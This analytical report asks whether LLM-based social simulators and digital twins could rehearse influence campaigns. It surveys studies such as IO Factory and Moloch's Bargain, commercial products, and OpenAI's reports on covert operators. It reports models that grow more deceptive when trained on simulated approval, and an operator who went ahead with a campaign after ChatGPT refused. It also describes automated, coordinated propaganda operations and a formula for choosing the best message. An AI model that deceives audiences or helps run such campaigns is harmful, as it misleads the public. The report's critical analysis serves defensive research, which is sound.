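The simulations need to resemble the systems that companies will deploy, and many don't. Deployed agents have tools, long instructions from their owners and sometimes money to spend. The GovSim agents are told that they are fishermen, so it isn't entirely clear whether a greedy catch reflects the model's own behavior or its portrayal of a fisherman. The extremist study has the same problem to a greater degree. Its ordinary agents play citizens with opinions about elections and vaccines, a role that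 few deployed agents will have. Its results are hard to apply to either people or deployed AI systems, because its agents are AI systems playing people.

Human fidelity does matter in some cases, such as when developers use simulated users to test assistants before release. An unrealistic user can make an assistant look safer than it is. In a test of whether a medical assistant notices an emergency, a simulated patient might list every symptom clearly and in order, while a real one might mention chest pain in passing and then ask about something else. The assistant could pass every simulated test and still fail with the real patient. This is a realistic worry because the digital twins discussed earlier showed more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they represented.

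Groups that mix people and AI agents are another exception. Piatti and colleagues suggest bringing people into GovSim, which would show whether a model that shares a lake with copies of itself can also share it with humans. Simulated people could replace humans in early tests, but only if they bargain, forgive and hold grudges roughly as people do. The Concordia contest already depends partly on this resemblance, because its organisers based the unfamiliar players on common human patterns, such as naive generosity and stubbornness. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can cooperate with those characters than that it can cooperate with people.

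Human fidelity is also essential when researchers want to learn about human society. Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, build agents from real online discussions and reward them for things people seek on social media, such as approval, new information and company. They hope policymakers could use such agents to try out moderation rules, and security analysts could use them to study influence operations. Both uses fail if the agents don't respond as real users would.

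The exceptions within alignment research mostly need a narrower kind of fidelity. To test an assistant, a simulated user must ask, misunderstand and push back as people do, but it needn't predict how many voters a slogan would win over. A cap on how accurately simulators predict the effects of political messages would therefore hinder alignment researchers only a little, and much less than a cap on realistic conversation would.

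## Rehearsing an influence campaign: what it means and which simulators do it

Someone rehearsing an influence campaign tries out versions of it on a simulated audience before using one on real people, so predicting the effects of political messages matters far more to them. Three other activities use the same technology and are easy to confuse with rehearsal.

| Activity | Who sees the messages | What the organiser gets |
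|---|---|---|
| Writing propaganda with a language model | Nobody yet | Text |
| Running automated accounts | Real people | Influence, and data on real reactions |
| Defensive exercise | Trainees | Practice at spotting and stopping a campaign |
| Rehearsal | A simulated audience | A reason to choose one version over another |

Someone who asks a model for 50 versions of a rumour doesn't know which would spread. They could find out by posting them from automated accounts, but that would expose the campaign to the public, and a platform might notice it. Rehearsing the campaign in a simulator is meant to show which versions would spread while keeping it private.

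In a defensive exercise, trainers stage a known type of attack and trainees try to detect it. *Simulating Online Behaviours and Threat Patterns for Training against Influence Operations* (Oliveri, Dey and Gadek, 2025) describes a generator of artificial social networks for such exercises. The simulated users follow simple rules, and messages spread from account to account somewhat like a forest fire. The generator doesn't estimate whether anybody would believe a message, and it doesn't need to, because the trainees are learning to recognise fake accounts that act together.

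In practice, rehearsing an influence campaign can be hard to distinguish from running one or from testing defenses against one. The simulators in this section generate their own propaganda, and the agents that post it to simulated users could in principle post it to real ones. Red teams, which attack a system to find its weak points, have to compare attacks to learn which is the most dangerous, and a campaigner would make the same comparison. Whether a simulation was a rehearsal can therefore depend on how someone later uses the results.

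Hostile agents are already common in this research. *Agent-based simulation of online social networks and disinformation* (Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor et al., 2025) compares its simulator with 12 earlier systems and studies and counts five that included hostile agents.

### IO Factory

IO Factory, published in August 2026, simulates a campaign from initial audience research to final evaluation. It has three kinds of actor. Civilians are the audience whose opinions the program measures. Operators are accounts that promote the campaign. A manager, which never posts, reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends the operators private guidance. All of them run on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, and OASIS supplies the simulated platform.

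The main experiments had 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators. Opinions in a simulated network can drift without any campaign, so Olejnik and colleagues paired every run with a baseline run that had the same civilians, platform and rules but no operators or manager. They then calculated the "directional lift" from the average civilian opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10:

directional lift = ± (change with the campaign − change without it)

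The sign is plus if the campaign is meant to raise an opinion and minus if it is meant to lower it, so a positive lift always means that the campaign moved opinion in the intended direction. Suppose average trust in public institutions falls from 5.0 to 4.6 during a campaign against them, and from 5.0 to 4.9 in the baseline. The difference between the changes is −0.3, so the lift is 0.3.

Olejnik and colleagues ran one campaign with two aims and another with one, using 13 pairs of runs for each.

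| Aim | Directional lift | Share of measured exposures that changed an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% |

These shifts are only 1% to 4% of the scale, even though there was one operator for every ten civilians. All three are statistically significant, which shows that the simulator gives consistent results from run to run, not that people would respond the same way. The results also don't show that trust is easier to destroy than to build, because the two campaigns differed in subject and number of aims as well as direction.

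### A rule that assumes persuasion

The lifts come from a formula that the researchers set before each run. When a civilian encounters a post that qualifies for measurement, a language model acting as a judge rates the post, and the program calculates how far the civilian's opinion moves:

change = persuasiveness × trust × personal weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence

| Factor | What it represents | Where it comes from |
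|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | How convincing the post is | The judge |
| Trust | How much the civilian trusts the account that posted it | The civilian's stored data |
| Personal weight | How strongly this civilian responds to messages | The civilian's stored data |
| Repetition | A discount for having seen the same post before, down to a set minimum | A count of earlier exposures |
| Update rate | How easily opinions on this subject move | The researchers' settings |
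| Direction | Whether the post pushes the opinion up or down | The judge |
| Confidence | How sure the judge is of its reading | The judge |

For example, Anna's trust in public institutions is 5, and she sees a post that calls them corrupt. With invented values of 0.6 for persuasiveness, 0.5 for trust, 1 for personal weight, 1 for repetition, 0.1 for the update rate, −1 for direction and 0.8 for confidence, the change is −0.024, and her trust falls to 4.976. If the repetition factor is 0.5 the second time she sees the post, her trust falls by another 0.012.

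The formula has no term for a reader who sees through a post and moves the other way. Anna's opinion doesn't change if a factor is zero or the judge's reading is too weak to count, but otherwise it moves in the direction of the post. A thousand accounts that all push in one direction will therefore shift the average opinion that way almost automatically. Doubling the update rate would roughly double the shift.

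Citing these results as evidence that such campaigns persuade people would be circular. Olejnik and colleagues write that the results "do not estimate real-world persuasion", and that any claim about the outside world would require calibration and comparison with real observations. They see their contribution as making a campaign traceable, so that a researcher can work back from a change in opinion to the posts and accounts behind it.

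The campaign with two aims produced almost the same lift on both, but by the end about 2.9% of the civilians' measured posts were about trust in Russia and only 1.0% were about eating insects. An analyst who judged success by how much people discussed each subject would have thought the Russia half of the campaign had done far better.

The published experiments compare running a campaign with running none, whereas a campaigner would want to compare two campaigns with the same aim. IO Factory could run that comparison, but it would favour whichever posts the judge model rates as more persuasive. The result would be reliable only if the judge can rank similar messages accurately, and there is limited evidence that it can.

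*How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, a blog post by Olejnik, describes the work more boldly than the paper does. People chose the aims, direction and limits, and the models then chose every action. The word "autonomous" is fair in that sense, but it describes how the campaign operated, not whether it persuaded anybody. Even if the civilians are unrealistic, the experiment shows that an open-weight model can keep a long campaign going without step-by-step direction. That is more a reason to worry about automated accounts than about rehearsal, though real accounts would also have to survive a platform's attempts to remove them.

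### Asking the agents what they believe

In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) at the University of Murcia measure belief without a fixed formula. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents and varied the share of accounts the attacker controlled across seven levels, from 0% to 45%, running each setting five times. Conventional code determines when an ordinary agent reads, posts or shares, and a language model writes the text.

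The researchers measured reach and belief separately. Reach is the share of ordinary agents that read at least one of the attacker's messages. To measure belief, the researchers gave the model an agent's persona and every post the agent had read so far, then asked it five questions about whether the campaign's claim was true. They did this once before the agent saw any messages and four times during the simulation.

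| Type of campaign | Reach | Agreement with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Introduces a new claim, about immigration | Low and variable with few attackers, above 80% when they held 30% of accounts | Fell without attackers, and rose only when they were numerous |
| Amplifies a common claim, about China, Europe and the United States | Typically above 80% at every level | Rose without attackers, and only slightly more with them |
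| Contradicts a common claim, about the war in Ukraine | Above 90% in four of five runs with 4% attackers | Rose without attackers, and fell with them |

The campaign that amplified a common claim shows most clearly why reach shouldn't be treated as success. Nearly everyone saw its messages, but opinions changed barely more than they would have without it. The table can't show which type of campaign works best, because each one dealt with a different subject. For example, the ordinary agents may have held weaker views about Ukraine than about China. The simulated platform also had no moderation and no recommendation algorithm.

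This way of measuring belief has an advantage over IO Factory's because it can record that a message had no effect or backfired. But the results are still a language model's guesses about what a persona would believe after reading some posts, and the researchers didn't compare them with real people's answers. Since simulations often produce effects where human studies find none, a shift in these simulated beliefs is weak evidence that a campaign would work.

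Buitrago López and colleagues' summary score for belief change may also miss changes in overall agreement. They normalise each agent's five answers, then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of proportions differ. Normalising usually means scaling the numbers so that they add up to 1. If they did that, an agent whose five answers all rose from 0.2 to 0.8 would score zero, because the proportions would be unchanged. The average levels of agreement, which the table above describes, don't have this flaw.

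### Measuring the operators instead of the audience

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the attackers. The team, based mainly at the University of Southern California and the University of Naples, simulated 50 agents on a platform like X. Ten were operators who promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

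The operators worked under three conditions. In the first, they knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met every five steps to review results and propose tactics, and another agent combined the proposals into a plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Regular meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reposts that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
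| Similarity of operators' posts to each other (ordinary agents scored 0.61 to 0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Knowing their teammates gave the operators most of the coordination they achieved with meetings. Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents can organise themselves without a central plan, and state that they gave the agents no explicit guidelines for coordination. However, the appendix describes the prompt for the second condition as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", so it's unclear how much of the increase came from knowing the names alone. Coordination also had little room to increase, because ten operators with one goal already reposted mostly each other.

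The study's closest substitute for measuring belief is a count of the ordinary agents who used the hashtag, but Orlando and colleagues point out that using a hashtag doesn't imply agreeing with it. Coordination didn't bring in a more varied audience or more comments per post. The results are therefore more useful to someone designing a detector for coordinated accounts than to someone choosing a message.

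Operators made up an unusually large share of the simulated accounts, at 20% in this study and about 9% in IO Factory. On a platform with 100 million users, either share would mean millions of fake accounts.

### A cooperation tool with a new purpose

Concordia, the framework behind the contest on cooperation between strangers, is also the basis for a simulator of manipulation. In *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) connected Concordia to a server running Mastodon, an open-source social network. Agents in a fictional town, Storhampton, open the app during the day and argue about a mayoral election. The candidates are Bill, who promises tax breaks and jobs, and Bradley, who promises environmental rules and social programmes. Every half hour of simulated time, the program polls each agent on how it would vote.

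The agents needed little change to adapt the framework for this purpose. The ordinary voters' goal, to have a good day and vote, comes from an election example that Concordia already included. For the manipulation experiment, Touzel and colleagues gave one voter, Glenn, the goal of winning support for Bill by underhand means such as misinformation, and had him use the app more often.

In the control run with 20 agents, Bradley started ahead and lost his lead over the day. With Glenn present, the lead was almost gone after five steps. With 100 agents, Glenn made little difference. Touzel and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the larger group diluted his influence. But each version appears to have run only once, and with so few voters a handful of changed minds could produce the same pattern by chance. Bradley's early lead may also come from the left-leaning tendency researchers have found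 in language models.

*SandboxSocial* (Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2025) presents a later simulator from the same group as a tool for developing defences. This simulator builds agents and posts from real users' data and lets the agents exchange images as well as text. Both changes should make it more useful to defenders. Campaigners would want them too, especially the use of real data, which could let them build a simulated audience from the people they want to reach.

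### Training a model to win over an audience

In a rehearsal, a person looks at the results and picks a message. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) automated that choice and used it repeatedly to train a model. They wanted to know how learning from a simulated audience's approval affects a model's honesty.

El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three tasks: selling a product, campaigning for a candidate and posting about a news story. Each model wrote two messages from the same source material. Twenty personas, played by GPT-4o-mini, explained what they thought of each message and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, "text feedback", they also trained it to predict what the personas had thought.

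The models had instructions to stay truthful. After training, another language model checked how often their messages contained deceptive or harmful material. The table shows some of the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the simulated audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task and model | Win rate of the trained model | Problem | Before training | After training |
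|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The trained models became more deceptive although nobody had asked them to. One described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78. The models probably invent details because the simulated audience judges only the messages and can't check claims against the source, so an appealing invented detail helps a message win as much as a true one would. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they have other sources of information.

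The strength of the evidence varies a lot. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, and the increase was almost the same each time El and Zou repeated the check. The sales result is much weaker, because in two of the three runs of that check the trained and untrained models had the same rate of misrepresentation, 2.54%. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in the election task with a 22.3% rise in disinformation that came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points with that training method.

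El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by demographic facts. The trained models again won more often. On average, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation increased, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Training on a simulated audience can make a model less honest, depending on the model, the task and how the researchers describe the audience.

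This is the only experiment in this section that included a test on people. Participants compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained versions of Llama and preferred the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's rate of 55.9%. This is good evidence that what a model learns from simulated customers can carry over to real ones. However, the test covered only stated preferences about electronics, and El and Zou didn't repeat it for election messages or social media posts.

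The findings matter to honest organisations too. A health agency that repeatedly revises a leaflet to get a better response from a simulated audience could end up with a claim that its own doctors wouldn't support, even if nobody intended to mislead. The agency would need to check the facts in the version it chooses, because the simulated audience's response doesn't measure accuracy.

### The defensive case

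Nearly all researchers who build these simulators give defensive reasons. The most basic is that they can't ethically manipulate real people to see what works. Touzel and colleagues argue that this gives manipulators an advantage, because they can try anything they like on the public while defenders can't run controlled experiments. A simulator would help correct the imbalance. The argument is weaker when the manipulators are small groups with no large audience to experiment on.

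Platforms also share little data, and nobody can rerun a real campaign with one thing changed. *Large-Language-Model-Powered Agent-Based Framework for Misinformation and Disinformation Research* (2023), an early paper by members of the Murcia group, proposed using simulated networks to test countermeasures without depending on the platforms. In its example, GPT-4 added context to a misleading message, labelled posts for accuracy and emotion, and checked facts as the discussion went on.

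Researchers also simulate campaigns to test detectors, because in a simulation they know exactly which accounts belong to the campaign, which they rarely know for certain with real accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) suggests that simulation may be the only reliable way to see how large groups of coordinated AI agents behave, because defenders have no access to an attacker's system.

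*TeleTwin* provides the best test of that idea, and the results are mixed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis, who built the simulator, inserted fictional campaigns into real messages from 195 Telegram channels and then into a simulated version of the same network. In the real data, a detector that looks for posts with similar meanings found every busy campaign, even when the posts were reworded or translated, but it struggled with quiet ones. In the simulation, it did little better than chance. Posts from the ordinary simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than posts from real channels, so the whole network looked like one coordinated campaign.

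A simulated attacker placed in real data was thus far more useful for testing the detector than a fully simulated network. That approach needs no simulated audience, which is the part a campaigner needs for a rehearsal. Training exercises like those of Oliveri and colleagues can also do without a realistic audience. The defenders who need one are those testing whether a warning label or a correction changes what people believe, and they need the same effect fidelity as a manipulator.

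So far the attacks are further along than the defences. IO Factory, the 2026 Murcia experiments, the study by Orlando and colleagues and the Storhampton election all simulate campaigns, but none reports testing a countermeasure, and most leave that to future work. Researchers need a working attack before they can test a defence against it. Until they run those tests, however, the defensive benefit is mostly unrealised, while anyone can already read how the simulated campaigns performed.

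Some researchers limit what they release. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used only invented organisations and rumours, and they published their detectors and data labels but withheld the campaign texts and prompts. Other researchers can ask them for the program that generates the campaigns. This keeps the most reusable part of the attack from being publicly available, and defenders lose little because they can still check how the detectors performed.

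## Who simulates audiences today

Companies are the best-documented users of simulated audiences, because the startups that sell them often name their clients. The evidence about political campaigns is thinner and comes mostly from unnamed operatives. At least one military contractor offers simulated audiences for information operations, but it hasn't shown that anyone has used them in one. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that anyone has rehearsed a real covert influence campaign on generative agents.

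### Simile

Simile, which three of the Stanford interview study's authors co-founded, sells companies access to digital twins. In July 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million. According to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, the company began with two-hour interviews of 1,000 people chosen to represent the wider population. It used the interviews to design a core model of human behaviour, then compared the model's answers with new answers from the same people. It has since added data from a few million people through the polling company Gallup and other partners. A client picks a population on Simile's website and runs a simulation on it. The price rises with the number of agents, which can reach the millions.

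The best-known client is CVS Health, an American pharmacy and health company. Millions of patients never collect their prescriptions and many others stop taking their medicine early, so in 2025 CVS used 400,000 twins to look for ways to change that. The attempt to influence patients was benign, but The Star doesn't report how many more of them took their medicine afterwards. On Simile's website, a CVS executive praises the chance to "fail safely in a controlled environment", but CVS isn't neutral, because its venture fund has invested in Simile.

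Simile's head of product puts its accuracy at 85% to 99%, depending on the scenario and population. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, notes that these figures come from the company. They are hard to interpret without knowing whether Simile measured normalised accuracy, the plain share of matching answers or the match with population averages.

Gallup is testing whether AI agents can simulate survey responses. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* (Marlar and Ritter) describes agents built from interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel. In early tests, the distribution of simulated answers was close enough to the real one for Gallup to continue, particularly on questions related to the interviews. Gallup won't use simulated answers in its published estimates. It plans to measure how fast accuracy falls as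 questions move away from the interview topics, and how fast the agents go out of date. A campaigner would need to know both, since campaigns often involve new claims about recent events. Gallup calls this validation independent, but it is also developing new sets of agents with Simile.

Adobe's research division ran a separate test of agents built from interviews. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about how they work, then asked both the workers and their agents to evaluate ideas for AI products. The agents approximated the group's spread of answers but couldn't replicate the individuals they represented. That may be enough for a company deciding which product to build, but it would be a poor basis for tailoring a message to one person.

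Simile's *The Simulation Company* argues that pilots, surgeons and actors all practise before the real thing, while decisions that affect millions of people go untested. This is a reasonable argument for simulating a health policy, but a propagandist could also make it.

### Aaru and tests of similar methods

Aaru, a competitor valued at nearly $1 billion, builds its simulated populations from public and licensed data, which is faster than interviewing people. *AI开始预测人类* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, lists McDonald's and the consulting firm EY among Aaru's clients. In its best-known demonstration, Aaru repeated a complex EY survey in one day and closely matched the original results. But the survey already existed, and a close match on one survey doesn't show how Aaru would do on others.

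Aaru also forecast the 2024 US presidential election and got it wrong. One miss in a close race is weak evidence against the method, but the forecast was a fairer test than the EY survey because nobody knew the result when Aaru made it.

The polling firm Verasight has tested similar methods on a wider range of questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), its researchers built the best simulated poll they could. They drew 1,000 agents from census records and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each agent's party, ideology, past vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each agent was to choose each answer. The table shows the average gap between the simulated and real percentages across the possible answers.

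| Question | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate to support for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 |

The first two errors are close to what a second real poll of 1,000 people would produce. Pollsters have also asked the questions behind them thousands of times, and party loyalty predicts most of the answers. The events in Venezuela happened after the model's training ended. A campaign that wants to know how voters see this morning's news would likewise be asking about events that came after training.

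Using 5,000 agents instead of 500 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. If Simile's twins have similar errors, paying for a larger panel will reduce random variation in a client's results but leave most of the error. A larger panel could still help with narrow groups.

The errors were larger within each party, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. The simulated members of both parties were too moderate, whereas the Stanford agents given only demographic facts followed ideology too closely. One possible reason is that Verasight asked for probabilities, which allowed the model to hedge. Morris and colleagues tested their own system, not Aaru's or Simile's, and their employer sells polls of real people, so it gains if simulated ones look bad. Even so, a campaign aimed at one party's supporters shouldn't assume that a simulation that is accurate nationally is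 also accurate for them.

### Personas that anyone can use

Simile and Aaru can turn customers away, but nobody can turn away users of an open collection of personas. MatrAIx, a project led by researchers at Harvard, MIT and other institutions, has generated 8.3 billion personas, roughly one for every person alive. MatrAIx's *Simulating the World with 8.3 Billion Persona Agents* advertises 1,290 persona attributes and the ability to run the personas through surveys, chatbot conversations, websites and apps. In one example, a persona chooses which of four shopping offers would make it buy today.

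MatrAIx's personas are synthetic, so their huge number doesn't mean it has a twin of every real person. Huxiu reports that agents behaved as their personas specified in 91.5% of cases across 400 controlled experiments. This figure measures how well the agents stay in character, not how well they predict real people.

### Political campaigns

Political campaigns simulated voters long before language models existed. In 1960, the Simulmatics Corporation, which employed several American social scientists, wrote reports for John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign. It sorted more than 100,000 old poll interviews into 480 types of voter, such as lower-income white Catholic women in eastern cities who supported the Democrats. To estimate what would happen if Kennedy's Catholicism became a major issue, the researchers assumed that some Protestant Democrats would desert him and some Catholic Republicans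 would join him. A computer then added up the effects by state.

Simulmatics concluded that Kennedy had already lost most of the votes he would lose over his religion, and that he would do better to confront prejudice openly. He did, but his advisers had other reasons to recommend this, so the simulation's influence is hard to judge. The simulated voters, like other rule-based agents, couldn't interpret a speech, so the researchers had to decide how each type of voter would react.

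During Britain's 2024 election, the polling company Ipsos openly experimented with AI personas. According to Research Live's *A new lens*, its researchers were particularly interested in undecided voters in close constituencies. In Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, four out of five personas switched to a candidate whose party they hadn't previously preferred after reading local candidates' statements. News summaries of the televised debates had little effect. A short statement is unlikely to change the minds of 80% of real voters, so this looks like another case of simulated people exaggerating an effect. Ipsos cautioned that its personas couldn't fully reproduce human decisions and recommended them mainly for early creative work.

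Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (April 2026) is the clearest report of campaigns themselves using generative agents. Ahead of the American midterm elections, Republican operatives were using Aaru to simulate voters in a particular area, poll them and predict how they would respond to advertisements. They also used MiroFish, a free simulator where they could load polls and news stories and ask, for example, how voters would react if the war with Iran ended.

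Axios relied largely on unnamed operatives and identified no race in which a simulation changed a decision. It also cited a survey in which 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used AI daily, but those figures cover all uses of AI, including writing emails. The Axios report is good evidence that some campaigns have tried simulated voters, but it provides little evidence of how much they rely on them.

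Guo Hangjiang, an undergraduate in China, built MiroFish, according to Reliable Data Engineering's *What If You Could Run the Future Before It Happens?* (2026). MiroFish runs on OASIS, according to the software site Starlog. OASIS, which researchers published in 2024, had therefore reached American political operatives by early 2026. The tests of OASIS against real rumours are little help in judging a forecast about the end of a war.

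More uses may become public later. The public learned about Simulmatics only after Kennedy had won. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) gives the similar example of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which claimed to have little interest in data while using the firm Cambridge Analytica to exploit voters' social media data. The article predicts that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not become known until 2027 or later.

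Some people in the industry already worry about overuse. On the day of the midterms, Allen Porter warned campaigns in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026) that the main danger is an answer that sounds reasonable. A manager who asks a model what undecided voters thought of last night's debate will get a convincing reply within minutes, although no voter gave it.

### Rules for a simulated focus group

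Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fake Plastic Voters* that whether a party can trust a simulated focus group depends first on what the party wants to learn. The party needs a human group to find out how voters make sense of an issue together, because simulated participants agree too readily, drift out of character and underrepresent minority views. It can use a simulation to compare messages, within limits that depend on how serious an error would be.

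| What the party does with the result | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|
| Discusses it internally | A model playing voters from a short description, or agents built on voter data |
| Makes limited, reversible choices, such as allocating staff | Agents built on voter data, ideally corrected with a quick check on real people |
| Buys advertising or targets voters | Agents corrected with real people, and then human focus groups or experiments before anything goes out |

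They illustrate these rules with an imagined party that has three messages for swing voters. The simulation ranks message A first and C last, so the party drops C. Real focus groups then prefer B, which they find more relatable. The party uses simulated groups again to see how B holds up when an opponent attacks its cost. The party then rewrites B and tests the new version on people. Because the example is fictional, it explains the procedure but doesn't show that it picks better messages.

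Novelli and colleagues also expect simulation to change parties from within. Because simulated groups are cheap, a faction could keep commissioning new ones until it gets the result it wants. Strategists who stop meeting voters may also lose the ability to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm, and they can't recover it in the middle of a crisis. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, worries in Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that leaders will learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks and then repeat it to the public, which may come to believe it.

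The same tools can serve an attack without any new capability, so Novelli and colleagues would bar parties from three uses, however accurate the simulation is: simulating another party's voters to design attacks, using simulated voters to craft messages that discourage particular groups from voting, and refining disinformation on simulated focus groups. The first ban seems too broad because it would cover truthful criticism of an opponent's record, which parties have long tested on human focus groups. The other two cover harms that would be wrong however a party planned them.

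### Military interest

Aptima, an American defence contractor, promotes a system for military "information operations", which are efforts to influence what adversaries and populations believe and do. It argues that today's tools measure how audiences reacted only after a message has spread. In its system, "human digital twins" of individuals and communities interact with simulated friendly and hostile forces. Users could test messages before releasing them and "rehearse campaigns against adaptive adversaries". They could also look for psychological weaknesses to defend against before an enemy exploits them, but an attacker would search for the same weaknesses in the same way.

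Aptima's marketing is unusually direct in offering rehearsal as a service, but it names no customer, operation or test result, even though the company criticises the use of unvalidated AI in this field. Its head of AI was due to speak at a 2026 conference on information operations hosted by the US Department of War. That shows interest on both sides, but not that the department bought or used the system.

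American military research on simulated audiences predates generative agents. In 2017, the research agency DARPA launched SocialSim, a programme to simulate how information spreads and changes online. The programme's existence does not show that anyone used its simulations to plan a campaign.

The best-known Chinese cases concern automated accounts and profiling more than simulated audiences. A 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute, follows the career of Chinese military researcher Li Bicheng and his work on social bots and generative AI. Such research can reveal a military's interests, but it doesn't show what has been deployed. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked papers from the Chinese company GoLaxy that included profiles of more than 100 members of the US Congress and plans for AI-generated propaganda. GoLaxy denied building bot networks or psychological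 profiles. Such profiles could become personas in a simulated audience, but their existence doesn't show that anyone tested messages on them.

### What covert operators do with AI

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes several covert campaigns whose operators used ChatGPT. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked in October 2025 for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. The plan included fake accounts, complaints from invented foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

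The user's reports mention 300 operators in one province and experiments with open-weight Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Operators used AI to monitor discussions, profile targets, translate, create content and write internal documents. One unit claimed to have made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, with fewer than 150 of those posts receiving more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI's investigators found videos from the Takaichi campaign on YouTube, none with more than four views.

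In another case, accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, asked ChatGPT for a batch of seven posts, and investigators found six of them on X. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The wording also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of audience size, but audience size probably mattered far more. Other operators produced comments defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina, or articles for African news sites under the name of an academic who doesn't appear to exist.

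None of these cases involves a simulated audience. In the Chinese case, this is meaningful evidence that the operators didn't rehearse on one, because the status reports were internal and referred to more than 100 tactics, and their author had little reason to hide a rehearsal from colleagues. But OpenAI can see only what people do on its own service, and these operators also ran other models on their own machines. If they had rehearsed the campaign there, OpenAI would probably not have known.

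The posts themselves wouldn't show whether a simulator was used, either. Someone who saw a Takaichi meme couldn't tell whether its makers had used one to pick it from 50 drafts or had simply liked it best. Proof would have to come from the operators' side, such as leaked logs showing several versions of a message and the simulated reactions to each.

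## Whether rehearsal would help a manipulator

The lack of public evidence for rehearsal may only mean that few manipulators have tried it, so it doesn't settle whether rehearsal would work. The argument for concern rests on four claims:

1. Simulators rank messages or tactics better than guesswork.
2. The ranking holds for real people.
3. Manipulators can't get an equally good ranking as cheaply or secretly by testing on real people.
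4. A shortage of good messages is what limits manipulators' success.

If any of these is false, rehearsal does little to help a manipulator. Each can also be partly true, so it is useful to know how much difference choosing a better message makes.

### What a better choice is worth

Suppose a campaigner has N drafts of a message and uses the one that a simulator scores highest. On average, it will beat a draft picked at random by about

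gain = r × σ × m

Here r is the correlation between the predicted and true effects of the drafts, and σ is the standard deviation of the true effects, which is large if some drafts work much better than others. m is how many standard deviations the highest of N scores typically lies above the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, m is about 1.5 for 10 drafts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The formula includes r because the true effect of a draft that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, only r standard deviations above the mean.

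Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaigner has 100 drafts whose true effects on a yes-or-no question have a standard deviation of one percentage point. A simulator with r = 0.2 would gain the campaigner 0.5 points, and one with r = 0.8 would gain 2 points.

A test on real people has an r too, because chance affects its results. If 1,000 people see each draft and about half of them answer yes, the typical random error is 1.58 points, which is larger than the real differences between drafts. The correlation is then

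r = σ ÷ √(σ² + error²) = 1 ÷ √(1² + 1.58²) ≈ 0.53

A simulator with r = 0.53 would therefore replace 100,000 respondents. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) put the price of such tests at $2.50 per respondent, based on what practitioners told them.

| Simulator's r | Gain from choosing among 100 drafts (points) | Respondents needed to rank all 100 as accurately | Cost of those respondents |
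|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | About 10,000 | $26,000 |
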